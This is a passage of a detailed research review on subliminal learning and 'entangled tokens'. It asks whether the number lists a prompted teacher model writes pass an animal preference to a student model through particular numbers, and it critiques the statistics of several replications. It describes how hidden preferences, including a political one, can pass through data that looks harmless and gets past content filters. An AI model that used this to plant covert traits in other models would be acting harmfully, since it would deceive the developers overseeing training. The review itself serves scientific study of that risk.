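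Chauhan and Shah identify a way that measuring the effect as a ratio can mislead. They first divided the animal's probability after the prompt by its probability before the prompt, the baseline. Rare animals seemed to respond far more strongly, and the baseline explained about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio. But because the baseline is the denominator, animals with low baselines would get large ratios even if the probability after the prompt had nothing to do with the baseline. When they used the difference between the two probabilities instead, the baseline explained only 9% of the variance.

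The difference is also biased, though. An animal that goes from 0.001% to 0.1% becomes a hundred times more likely but gains only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 89 for "cat". Reporting both probabilities for every animal is safest, and would also have prevented the confusion over the owl.

Chauhan and Shah propose another control, a neutral prompt such as "the number is *n*", which expresses no love for the number. They found the effect in the instruction-tuned version of a small Llama model and hardly at all in the version without that tuning. If tuning taught the model to react specifically to talk of preferences, the neutral prompt should not change its stated animal preference. But tuning might only have taught the model to follow instructions more closely, in which case the neutral prompt should also affect the tuned model more than the untuned one. The result matters for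 subliminal learning too, because the teacher's lists contain numbers but no statements of love for them.

Finally, someone should let the model answer freely, because a probability measured after "My favorite animal is the" leaves out the replies in which the model would have explained that it is a language model and has no favourite. A few dozen sampled replies would be plenty to detect a jump from 1% to 90%, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the 5% significance level requires about 770 replies under each prompt. Spreading the replies over the 50 questions that Nief and colleagues put to their student models would make the results of prompting and fine-tuning comparable.

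## Do independent checks find the same effect?

Two researchers outside Zur and colleagues' group looked for the link in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Kargi Chauhan put numbers in the prompt, measured the effect on animals, and found one for nearly every animal. *Was It Owl a Dream* put animals in the prompt, followed the numbers through the model's layers, and found almost no effect. Both results can be right, because a number could make a model favour an animal even if the animal doesn't make it favour the number. However, Zur and colleagues' hypothesis needs both directions. Neither researcher used Qwen, so neither result tests the jump from 1% to 90% for "cat".

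### Fifty-six animals

Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, tested 56 animals, from mammals to spiders. Chauhan and Shah describe the procedure in their later paper. They pair each animal with the numbers that gain the most probability when the prompt expresses love for that animal, such as "087" for owls and "747" for eagles. They report the ratio of the animal's probability with the number in the system prompt to its probability with an empty system prompt.

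The ratio was above 1 for 52 of the 56 animals and above 10 for 35 of them. It ranged from 0.1 for dogs, which the number made ten times less likely, to 3,363 for hamsters. The ratio for owls was 156.

The animals rank differently in Llama than in Qwen. "Cat" is Zur and colleagues' best example, but no number that Chauhan and Shah tried raised the probability of "cats" in Llama by more than a factor of 1.5. Prompting had little effect for "dog" in either model.

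Chauhan and Shah also asked whether Zur and colleagues had picked unusually responsive animals. They drew 10,000 random sets of four from the 56 animals and compared each set with owls, eagles, elephants and wolves, which they take to be the original choice. About 21% of the random sets were at least as extreme as those four. This is weak reassurance, because a test on four animals would detect only the most blatant selection.

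The researchers count 52 responsive animals by the ratio but 41 by the absolute change in probability, and call the lower count more conservative. But any rise in probability gives both a ratio above 1 and a positive difference, so on the same measurements the two counts would have to be equal. The lower count may average over several numbers where the higher one takes the best, or it may require some minimum rise. In either case, whether 11 of the animals count as responsive depends on the counting method.

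### The claim that 78% is artefact

The headline of Chauhan's blog report is that 78% of the entanglement effect is a measurement artefact. The figure comes from a regression that predicts the size of each animal's effect from five factors. The largest coefficient, −0.783, is for the animal's probability before the prompt, and Chauhan interprets it to mean that this factor explains 78% of the variance.

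A regression coefficient is not a share of variance. A standardised coefficient, usually written β, gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay put. The share that only this predictor can account for is the square of another quantity, the semipartial correlation:

$$sr^2 = \beta^2\,(1 - R_j^2)$$

Here *R*ⱼ² measures how well the other predictors predict this one. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (2025) gives an example of how much β and the semipartial correlation can differ. In a regression of ice-cream sales on temperature and humidity, temperature has a β of 0.659 but a semipartial correlation of 0.501, so it uniquely accounts for 25% of the variance in sales.

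The five factors in Chauhan's blog report together explain 73% of the variance, so the starting probability alone cannot explain the 78% claimed in the headline. If Chauhan's coefficient of −0.783 is standardised, the starting probability uniquely explains at most 0.783², or 61%, of the variance, and less if the five factors overlap.

A smaller oddity in the same table is that Chauhan gives 0.069 both as the plain correlation between vector similarity and effect size and as the coefficient of the geometric factor in the five-factor model. The two would be equal only by coincidence, or if similarity were unrelated to the other four factors.

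Chauhan and Shah don't repeat the 78% figure, and their paper calls the geometric mechanism "largely real", whereas the blog report called it "dramatically overstated". The main change was in the measure, from a ratio to a difference.

### A hundredfold rise and a doubling

The blog report is right that ratios make effects look enormous for answers that start out rare. If a number in the prompt raises one animal from 0.01% to 1% and another from 20% to 40%, the first increases 100-fold and the second only doubles, even though the second gains about 20 times as many percentage points.

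| | Before | After | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Rise in logit relative to the alternatives | Extra mentions per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare animal | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Common animal | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 1.0 | 200 |

By ratio the rare animal responds fifty times as strongly. Anyone who talks to the model will notice only the common one.

The ratio is still useful, though, because Zur and colleagues' hypothesis is about logits, and the rare animal's logit did increase more than the common animal's. The same increase of 4.6 would have taken the common animal from 20% to 96%. The ratio is a fair guide to the size of the logit increase as long as the animal stays rare, but a poor guide to what the model will answer.

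Chauhan's record ratio of 3,363 doesn't by itself show how likely the model became to name hamsters. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the starting probability must have been below 0.03%. It could have risen from 0.0001% to 0.3%, or from 0.02% to 67%, in which case the model would now usually name hamsters.

A very large ratio can reflect a very large change in behaviour. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on number lists from a teacher model they had told to love Donald Trump. The resulting student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's lists. They warn that relative measures depend heavily on the starting rate, but they also report the percentages, which show that this effect is large in absolute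 terms too.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting medical trials, requires trials to report both the relative and the absolute effect for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because doctors and patients tend to overrate a treatment when they see only the relative figure.

### Why rare animals gain most

Chauhan and Shah treat the link between rarity and ratio as circular, because the starting probability is part of the ratio. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) supports this concern by showing that two unrelated sets of measurements with the same mean and spread will produce a correlation of about 0.71 between the starting value and the percentage change. The starting value therefore explains about half the variance in the percentage change even when the measurements are unrelated, so the 70% that Chauhan and Shah found for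 the starting probability is less impressive than it looks.

Tu also explains that this doesn't settle the question, because measurements before and after a treatment are usually related, so zero correlation between them is the wrong baseline. He proposes comparing the spread of the values, relative to their mean, before and after. If the treatment changes every value by the same proportion, the relative spread stays the same.

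One can apply the idea to Chauhan and Shah's published figures, on the assumption that they put both probabilities on the same logarithmic scale. Their regression line has a slope of −0.545:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = c - 0.545\,\log P_{\text{before}}$$

Moving the starting probability to the right-hand side gives

$$P_{\text{after}} \propto P_{\text{before}}^{\,0.455}$$

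The exponent would be 1 if the number had multiplied every animal's probability by the same factor, and 0 if it had erased the model's earlier preferences. The slope and the 70% together imply that the logarithms of the animals' probabilities were about 58% as spread out after the prompt as before. By Tu's criterion, the rare animals did gain proportionally more, and this was not an artifact of using a ratio.

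The exponent suggests that the distribution may simply have become flatter, as it does when someone raises a model's temperature. This setting divides every logit by the same number before the softmax, and a temperature above 1 has the effect of raising the probabilities to a power below 1. An exponent of 0.455 corresponds to a temperature of about 2.2 instead of 1, which would shrink a 100-fold difference between two animals' probabilities to about 8-fold. Nearly every rare animal would become more likely and the old favourites less likely, whichever number is in the prompt, which looks much like the observed 52 rises and fall for dogs.

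The flattening account describes only the average effect. Chauhan and Shah took the best of several numbers for each animal, so different animals may have had different prompts, and the line leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. A tie between one number and one animal could account for some of that 30%. Their data can't separate such a tie from general flattening, because they compared every number with an empty prompt and never with a randomly chosen number.

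### Does similarity between vectors predict the effect?

Chauhan also tested the proposed cause, which is that "087" makes "owl" more likely because the two tokens share space in the unembedding matrix. If so, pairs with more similar vectors should show larger effects. Across the 56 pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and effect size was 0.069, so similarity accounted for about half a percent of the variance. The correlation with the plain dot product was even lower, at 0.020.

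Activation patching was the best of the three predictors, with a correlation of 0.192, or about 4% of the variance. In patching, a researcher copies the model's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". A model would normally continue with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" when researchers insert a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Patching therefore tests whether an internal state affects the output, which comparing vectors cannot show.

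These correlations are evidence against the geometric account, but weaker evidence than they appear. With 56 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.069 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.33. Chauhan measured the effect as a ratio, which depends mostly on how rare the animal was, and that variation would hide a modest influence of geometry. The 56 pairs also included only each animal's best-matching number. A better test of whether similarity matters would be to take a single animal, put each of Llama's 1,110 number tokens in the prompt in turn, and check whether the numbers closest to the animal's vector have the strongest effect.

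A comparison of two versions of the model gives better evidence that geometry isn't enough. Developers first train a base model to continue text and then tune it to follow instructions. Chauhan compared 20 animals in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and reported that 16 of the links appeared only after tuning, with none carried over from the base model. The unembedding vectors hardly changed during tuning (their entries correlate at 0.979), so any effect they have on their own should have appeared in the base model too, but it didn't.

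In the paper, 18 animals have a ratio above 1 in the tuned model and one does in the base model. The difference between 18 and 16 probably comes from the threshold. Chauhan and Shah list elephants, cats, dolphins and dogs as showing no entanglement in either version, although the ratios for elephants and cats were 1.9 and 1.5. Excluding these four leaves 16 of the 20 animals.

The base model has had no training on system prompts, so it may have failed because it treated "you love 087" as a stray sentence. A simple control would be to tell it that it loves owls. If it still didn't name owls, its failure with "087" would show nothing about the link between the two tokens. Chauhan and Shah call their own claim about the origin of the effect suggestive, since they did not intervene inside the model.

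### Watching the numbers through the layers

The author of *Was It Owl a Dream* set out to see the entanglement happen, with a tool called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A model like Llama consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running hidden state:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + F_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Normally only the last state meets the unembedding matrix *W* and becomes logits. The logit lens applies the same step, after the usual rescaling, to the state at every layer:

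$$u^{(\ell)} = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This gives a full set of logits for each layer, roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" and then "pilot:". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

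If "087" rises because "owl" rises, the lens should show their logits rising together. The author took the ten animals in Zur and colleagues' published data and, for each, the five numbers whose logits had risen most. For each of the 50 pairs, the author ran the model with a prompt that expressed love for the animal and again with a neutral prompt, recorded the difference in each logit between the two runs at every layer, and fitted a straight line through the differences. The animals' differences grew through the model, with an average slope of 0.18 (standard deviation 0.08), while the numbers' barely changed, with an average slope of 0.03 (standard deviation 0.04).

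Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so if these slopes are per layer, the animal's logit rises by about 2.9 from bottom to top and the numbers' logits by about 0.5. A gain of 0.5 makes a token 1.6 times as likely relative to tokens that didn't gain. This effect is small, but the crowding argument doesn't imply a larger one. The model's hidden state has 2,048 entries, and if its token vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for an animal among 1,110 numbers would have a cosine of about 0.07. If the hidden state moved straight towards the animal, that number's logit would rise with a slope of about 0.013, less than half the measured 0.03. The flat line rules out a number that rises in step with its animal, but it doesn't rule out a weak link.

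The author didn't run the control needed to tell whether there is a weak link. That control would test the five numbers that gained least in the published data. If they also showed a slope of 0.03, the slope would not be particular to the top five.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens gave implausible predictions for several model families. In two of them, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the word the model had last read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it also favoured some tokens over others until the very end, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Subtracting the neutral run should cancel much of a fixed bias like this, but it can't correct for what they call representational drift, in which a model encodes the same feature differently at different depths. If the middle layers carried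 "087" in a form that *W* doesn't read, the lens would still show a flat line. The tuned lens addresses drift by training a small translation step for each layer, but nobody seems to have tried it on entangled numbers.

This study took its 50 numbers from Zur and colleagues' published data and tested them in the 1-billion-parameter model, assuming that the same tokens are entangled in the 8-billion-parameter model. The published data and the new measurements don't agree well. In the published data, the top numbers for the peacock all rose by about 9. Over 16 layers, that is a slope of about 0.56, and a set containing five such slopes could not have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Even a jump confined to the last layer would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.04. The peacock's rise probably never occurred in the model this study examined, which would make sense if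 the published data came from a different model.

The author writes that nothing in the study is conclusive.

### Picking from the tail

The most useful observation in *Was It Owl a Dream* came from the published data and not from the lens. The author plotted the shifts of all the number tokens for each animal. Each animal had its own hump, with its own centre, so most of the information was in the animal and little in the particular number. One can write the shift of number *n* under a prompt about animal *a* as

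$$\Delta_{a,n} = \mu_a + \varepsilon_{a,n}$$

where *μ* is the shift common to all the numbers and *ε* is what is left for this one. The "entangled" numbers are those with the largest *ε*, and every hump has a right-hand edge even if *ε* is pure noise.

Geneticists call a version of this problem the winner's curse. They scan genetic variants, often around a million or more, for links with a disease and report the strongest. Those include variants that ranked high by luck as well as variants that matter. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) describes how the estimates for the reported variants tend to shrink when someone repeats the study, and how the highest-ranked estimates are expected to be the most exaggerated.

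In a genetic study, chance enters through the sample of patients, so repeating the study with new patients can show whether a result was luck. A language model computes the same logits every time it reads the same prompt, so rerunning a prompt would give the same top numbers and prove nothing. Here chance enters through the wording, so a useful check changes the wording. If "087" ranked first when the prompt expressed love for owls, but another number ranked first when the prompt called owls wonderful, the first result was due to the wording of the first prompt.

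The author takes the humps as a sign that the chosen numbers don't really become more likely, but this goes too far. A shift shared by all the numbers doesn't favour "087" over "512", but the leftover part, *ε*, can favour one number over another. If *ε* had a standard deviation of 0.3, the top number out of 1,110 would stand about 1.0 above the typical one, and its probability relative to that number would rise 2.7-fold, whether the cause was a crowded hidden state or an accident of training. A teacher that kept this tilt while writing its lists would pass it to the student. The published histograms are therefore compatible with the first half of Zur and colleagues' hypothesis, provided the tilt survives the move from a question about animals to a list of numbers.

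Independent checks give weaker support for the effect in the other direction, from number to animal. Velmurugan compared the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B and found an average correlation of 0.11 across the numbers. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the number that ranks first of 1,110 in one direction, about 3.3 standard deviations above average, should be only about 0.36 standard deviations above average in the other. The number that ranked first under an owl prompt would then bring up "owl" better than roughly 64% of the numbers, compared with 50% for a number chosen at random.

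## Could the number and the animal be linked in some other way?

A number in the prompt could make a model name an animal even if the two tokens were unrelated in the output layer. The model may have learned to associate them from its training text. It may also be responding mostly to the instruction to love something, in which case the choice of number would hardly matter.

### Associations from the training text

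Commenters on the entanglement work have suggested several everyday links between the numbers and the animals. One thinks "087" is "OWL" written in digits, just as "leet" is written "l33t" online. The 0 resembles an O and the 7 an upside-down L, but the 8 looks little like a W. Another points out that a book of American birds from 1827 has the snowy owl on plate 121. This commenter had seen ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude connect 121 with owls, though the effect was weak in a more recent try. The same person suggests that 747 could bring up eagles because of the aircraft.

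These are conjectures, and it is easy to come up with one for a number after the fact. The commenters used three different kinds of link, a spelling trick, a plate number and an aeroplane, to explain just two birds. None of them explains "23" and "cat", the strongest pair that Zur and colleagues report. In a fair test, people would write down their associations before anyone measures the effect.

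If the link comes from the training text, it should turn up in models from different companies, because they train on much of the same web text. Crowding doesn't predict this. A shared link would explain how a number found in Llama could also work in Qwen.

Associations can also be stronger in one direction than the other. A model that has read about plate 121 might go from "121" to owls but would be unlikely to go from owls to "121", because 121 has few other associations and owls have many. Small pushes in the output layer should work equally well both ways, so the weak agreement between the two directions that Velmurugan found in Llama fits learned associations better.

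One can test the digit-spelling idea by writing the number differently. Boonbandansook and colleagues got 93% with an ordinary decimal number, 75% when they wrote it in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai. From a baseline of 1%, the logit rose by 7.2, 5.7, 5.5 and 3.9 respectively, so even the Thai version kept more than half of the rise. Roman numerals don't look like an animal's name in digits, so the remaining effect must come from something else. It could depend on which number is used, or any number could have the same effect.

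Removing a leading zero would be another test. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of integers are. The researchers could reproduce the answers by combining two distances: the number of edits needed to turn one string of digits into the other, and the difference between the quantities on a logarithmic scale. So models treat a number partly as a string and partly as a quantity. "087" and "87" are the same quantity but different strings, and only "087" has a zero, which can be read as the letter O. If the spelling matters, "87" should increase the preference for owls much less than "087" does.

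### Semantic leakage

Researchers had described a similar effect with ordinary words before anyone reported subliminal learning. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When the prompt said that a man liked koalas, the model gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The researchers call this semantic leakage: the meaning of a word in the prompt influences an answer it should not affect. The prompt "You love the number 087", followed by a question about a favourite animal, has nearly the same form.

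To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts that mention a concept and paired each with a control that leaves it out, such as "His favorite food is". They ran both versions on 13 models and used other language models to score how close each answer was in meaning to the concept:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test answer}) > \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control answer}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

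The leak rate is the average score, expressed as a percentage. If the concept had no influence, it would be closer to the test answer about half the time, so 50% means no leakage. All 13 models scored above 50% on all three similarity measures, from 61.2% for GPT-4 on one to 85.5% for GPT-3.5 on another. Human judges also found leakage, but less of it. They put the largest Llama 3 model at 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% on the automatic measures.

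Llama models with instruction tuning leaked more than the base models they came from. These are the leak rates on one of the measures, BERTScore:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The difference for Llama 2 13B was the only one too small to be statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards answers that are specific and full of content, and a leaking answer is usually less generic. This partly fits Chauhan's finding that number links were almost absent in the base model and appeared only after tuning, but the base models in the table leak nearly as much as the tuned ones.

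A later study, *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025), ran the same 109 prompts on small Qwen2.5 chat models, including a compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter model that Zur and colleagues name. That copy scored 74.8% on one measure of leakage and 80.6% on another. Part of such a score comes from simple repetition, because a model that has just read about a house painted green and then mentions "a green house" also counts as leaking. Subliminal prompting doesn't have this problem, since repeating the number can't produce the name of an animal.

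The leak rate would be a poor tool for numbers, though. It can register a link between "087" and "owl" only if the scoring model already places the two close together, and we don't know whether any model does. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) also objects to the measure in general, because similarity scores between single words and whole sentences are ill-defined. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) avoids the problem in a study of secrets that a model is told to hide. The model writes an unrelated text, and a second model has to pick the secret from two candidates. The same test could be used for numbers, with the second model asked whether the writer of a story loved 087 or 512. If it guessed right more often than chance, the number must have influenced the story, and we wouldn't need to know in advance how.

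A leak rate also measures how often answers move towards the concept, not how far. The best guide to the size of the effect is *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026), which gave models a sentence such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and measured how much it shifted the odds of the next word being "She" instead of "He". In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the average shift towards the stereotype was 0.71 in log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds. The reported jump for "cat" under "23" is 6.8 on the same scale. The comparison makes the effect of "23" look larger, because it sets the strongest pair anyone has reported against an average over 124 concepts. Still, a cosmetics store has a far more obvious connection with women than 23 has with cats. If leakage explains the jump, something must be making it much stronger than usual, perhaps the instruction at the end of the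 prompt to imbue the answers with love for the number.

### The instruction to love a number

Chen and colleagues also tested whether leakage depends on both sentences being about the same person. In "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", Henry's taste in animals should not affect Michael's favorite food, yet all nine models leaked, and four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The gender test gave a similar result: when someone merely walked past the cosmetics store, the shift in Qwen was 0.45, or 63% of the shift for someone who shopped there. So a concept can influence the answer just by being in the prompt. If entangled numbers work the same way, "Your neighbour loves the number 087" should have most of the effect of "You love the number 087".

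Numbers can shift a model's answers even when the prompt doesn't mention loving them. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) tested three Claude models by showing them five examples in which someone asks for a number and gets one, then asking them to pick 20 guests for a dinner party. Abram ran each set of numbers 100 times and counted guests from dark categories such as tyrants and villains. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, gave much the same guest list every time. Sonnet 4.6 invited more dark figures, and after numbers that extremist groups use as codes, it sometimes invited only Nazi leaders. Opus 4.6 was the most capable of the three, and its guest lists shifted two to four times less than Sonnet's.

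Sonnet's lists also got darker after lucky numbers like 777, and after five numbers that Abram had chosen because they mean nothing. Nonsense words in place of the numbers disrupted the task so badly that about 40% of its replies were nonsense too. Abram therefore separates the effect of having any examples in the prompt from the effect of what they contain. Subliminal prompting needs the same separation. The rise in the logit of an animal *a* when the prompt professes love for number *n* has two parts:

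$$\Delta_a(n) = \bar{\Delta}_a + \delta_a(n)$$

The rise in the animal's probability has two parts. The first is the average rise over all numbers placed in the same sentence, and the second is the difference between this number's rise and that average. Wording can explain only the first part. Entanglement and learned associations are explanations of the second.

The prompt's wording alone could produce both results that Zur and colleagues single out, even if neither number had any tie to its animal. Suppose every number raised the probability of "cat" to 90%. Then "23" would seem to have an enormous effect on cats, and "owl" could still be among the five most likely answers under "087", with a share of the remaining 10%. The reported success for 12 of 18 animals counts against this extreme version, because an effect that was the same for every number couldn't give all 12 a large share. Measuring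 the probability of "cat" under "087" and of "owl" under "23" would settle the question.

There is good evidence that an irrelevant statement of taste can change a model's performance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known right answers, adding lines such as "Your favorite color is green." These lines, or a made-up name, significantly changed performance in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of line, and mostly for the worse. Those figures exaggerate the effect of a typical line because they compare the worst of six colours or twelve names with no line at all, but a regression over all the lines also found a drop. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with 70 billion parameters or more, and the models in the entangled-token experiments are much smaller.

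Wording matters even more for numbers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, using 50 paraphrases of the question "Which of these two numbers do you prefer?" The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. However, the paraphrases shifted the choices, and for most of the patterns the shifts were clearly bigger for numbers than for baby names or invented cities. Models evidently have favourite numbers before a prompt tells them to love one, and a search by raw probability would find these too.

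### Tests that would separate the explanations

Semantic leakage requires a learned association, so the two are not really competing explanations. That leaves three to compare.

| Test | Crowded output layer | Learned association | Wording of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You love the number *n*", with *n* random | Weak for most numbers | Weak for most numbers | As strong as with the chosen number |
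| "The number is 087" | Weaker, but still there | Weaker, but still there | Gone |
| "087" in another model family | No better than other numbers | Better than most numbers | No better than other numbers |
| Numbers with no known association | Can work | Fail | Work |
| The same number in Roman numerals | Fails, since the tokens differ | Works, unless the link is digit spelling | Works |

Random numbers are the most urgent test, but they can't tell crowding from association, so the other tests are still necessary.

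It would help to develop the neutral wording by changing the sentence one piece at a time. "Your neighbour loves the number 087" keeps the love but attributes it to someone other than the model. "You hate the number 087" still gives the model a strong feeling, but the opposite one. If the number's presence alone is enough to make "owl" more likely, both sentences should have that effect, though perhaps a smaller one.

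A test in another model family needs many animals, since one success could be luck. One could find the best number for each of 18 animals in Llama and check its rank among all the numbers in an unrelated model. If nothing carried over, the ranks would average the 50th percentile, give or take about 7 points. An average at the 70th would be strong evidence for a shared source such as web text. A failure would be harder to interpret. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 personal attributes, such as a taste for risk, shift the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using one model's shifts to predict another's gave a median score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no shift. Even within a single model, shifts measured under one wording predicted those under a new wording less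 well than a fresh measurement did. Personal attributes have an obvious meaning, yet their effects carry over only in part, so a faint link between a number and an animal could easily fail to carry over even if it came from a shared source.

Numbers without associations are hard to find. Abram lists 742 as an arbitrary number, but it is also the Simpsons' house number. Measuring the associations would be better than guessing them. Some developers, including the makers of the OLMo models, publish their training text, and OLMo comes in base and instruction-tuned versions. One could count how often each number appears near the word "owl" in the training text, then check whether the count predicts how much the number raises the probability of "owl" in the tuned model. If the numbers with the largest effect rarely appear near the word, the model probably didn't learn the link from seeing the two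 together.

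## Do the same numbers carry the preference in fine-tuning?

Zur and colleagues proposed entangled tokens to explain how fine-tuning on number lists passes on a preference, and used subliminal prompting as a shortcut for testing the idea. The lists allow a more direct test. If "087" carries the preference for owls, a teacher with the owl prompt should write it unusually often, and a student trained on lists without this excess should not acquire the preference. Teachers seem to write their animal's numbers more often, but it is much more doubtful that students get the preference from those numbers.

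### Counting numbers in the teacher's lists

Zur and colleagues analysed the lists from the original experiment, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote while its system prompt told it to love one animal or another. They compared how often an animal's entangled numbers occur in its own lists and in the lists for other animals. If *f*ₐ(*b*) is the share of numbers in the lists for animal *b* that are entangled with animal *a*, one can write the ratio as

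$$R_a = \frac{f_a(a)}{\text{average of } f_a(b) \text{ over the other animals } b}$$

For most animals this ratio was above 1. Zur and colleagues also made a grid of such ratios, with a row for each animal's numbers and a column for each animal's lists. The highest values tend to lie on the diagonal, where the two animals match, so you can often tell which animal was in the teacher's prompt by counting numbers. This method fails for some animals, such as the elephant. Subliminal learning also tends to work poorly for these animals, and Zur and colleagues suggest that they may lack a strongly entangled number.

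This is better evidence than the prompting results because the numbers come from one test and the counts from another. A number that ranked first by luck in the favourite-animal question should be no more common than other numbers in lists that already existed, so the winner's curse doesn't apply.

An excess also has to be fairly large to be visible. Zur and colleagues give 30,000 as the number of sampled number tokens in one place and as the number of examples in another. Since an example can hold ten numbers, the sample could contain anywhere from 30,000 to 300,000 numbers. If all numbers from 0 to 999 were equally common, each would occur about 30 times in the smaller sample and 300 times in the larger one, with standard deviations of about 5.5 and 17. To stand out by two standard deviations, a number would have to be 37% more common than usual in the smaller sample, or 12% in the larger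 one. If token vectors pointed in random directions, a modest push towards "owl" would make the best-matched number only about 5% more common. A visible excess therefore suggests a closer tie than crowding alone would produce, such as an association from the training text.

It is still unclear whether these numbers came from Qwen or from Llama. If they came from Llama, the excess in Qwen's lists may depend on a link that both models share, even though they were trained separately.

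A number can be common in the owl lists without being what the student learns from, so the excess is not enough to support Zur and colleagues' claim that it "confirms that entangled tokens carry the signal for subliminal learning". Hu and colleagues measured how well different prompts predict the lists and showed that the teacher's prompt changes the lists as a whole. It may also change the order of the numbers and how each one depends on those before it. Counting the numbers doesn't show which of these changes affects the student.

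### The analogy with soft labels

To explain how a slight excess of a few rare numbers could teach a student anything about owls, Zur and colleagues compare it to a known effect in training one model on another's outputs. A hard label gives the student a single correct answer for each example, while a soft label gives it the teacher's whole probability distribution, including the small probabilities of the wrong answers.

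Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teacher models to memorise random labels, so that there was no rule to learn. They then trained student models on the teachers' soft labels for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. In the experiment closest to number lists, a GPT-2 teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences named the right class for 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the unseen sequences, respectively. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

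The simplest case, a model with two classes and *d* weights, shows why this is possible. The teacher's logit for an example is a weighted sum of its inputs, *z* = *w* · *x*. If the student knows the exact logit, each example gives it one linear equation in the *d* unknown weights. With *d* examples it can solve for all of them, and it then gives the teacher's answer to every example, seen or unseen. If the student sees a share *ρ* of the teacher's *n* examples, it needs

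$$\rho n \ge d$$

The teacher can memorise at most about 2*d* random labels, so this is possible whenever *ρ* is above one half. With 1,600 weights and a share of 0.8, the teacher must have memorised 2,000 examples. The student trains on 1,600 of them and recovers the labels of the other 400. In the experiment, recovery was nearly complete at 1.26 examples per weight, compared with the predicted 1.25.

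Behrens and Zdeborová gave their students the full soft labels. Zur and colleagues add the idea that a large sample of the teacher's output leaks nearly as much. On average that is correct. If the teacher's probabilities are *p* and the student's are *q*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The left side is the average loss on tokens drawn from the teacher, and the right side is the loss on its soft labels. But almost every position in the lists follows a different run of numbers, so the student gets only one draw from each distribution and can recover only what the distributions have in common. Behrens and Zdeborová also flattened the GPT-2 teacher's soft labels with a temperature of 20. A token whose logit is 10 below the top token's then gets 61% as much probability as the top token. At the ordinary temperature of 1, it gets about 1/22,000 as much,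 so a sample would rarely contain it.

Another of their experiments is a problem for the analogy. When they erased one class from the soft labels of all the other classes, the student's accuracy on that class dropped sharply, while its accuracy on the rest stayed almost normal. The filter in subliminal learning does something similar to "owl", because the student isn't shown how much probability the teacher gave it. In the soft-label experiment, the other entries didn't make up for the missing one, but Zur and colleagues' explanation requires "087" to make up for the missing "owl".

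A language-model student has an advantage over those students because it starts as a copy of the teacher and so already has a vector for "owl". It needs only a change in its hidden state that favours that vector, and the lists could teach it that change without containing the word. But the student would then be copying the teacher's overall state, and no particular number would have to be tied to the owl.

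### Removing the unlikely tokens

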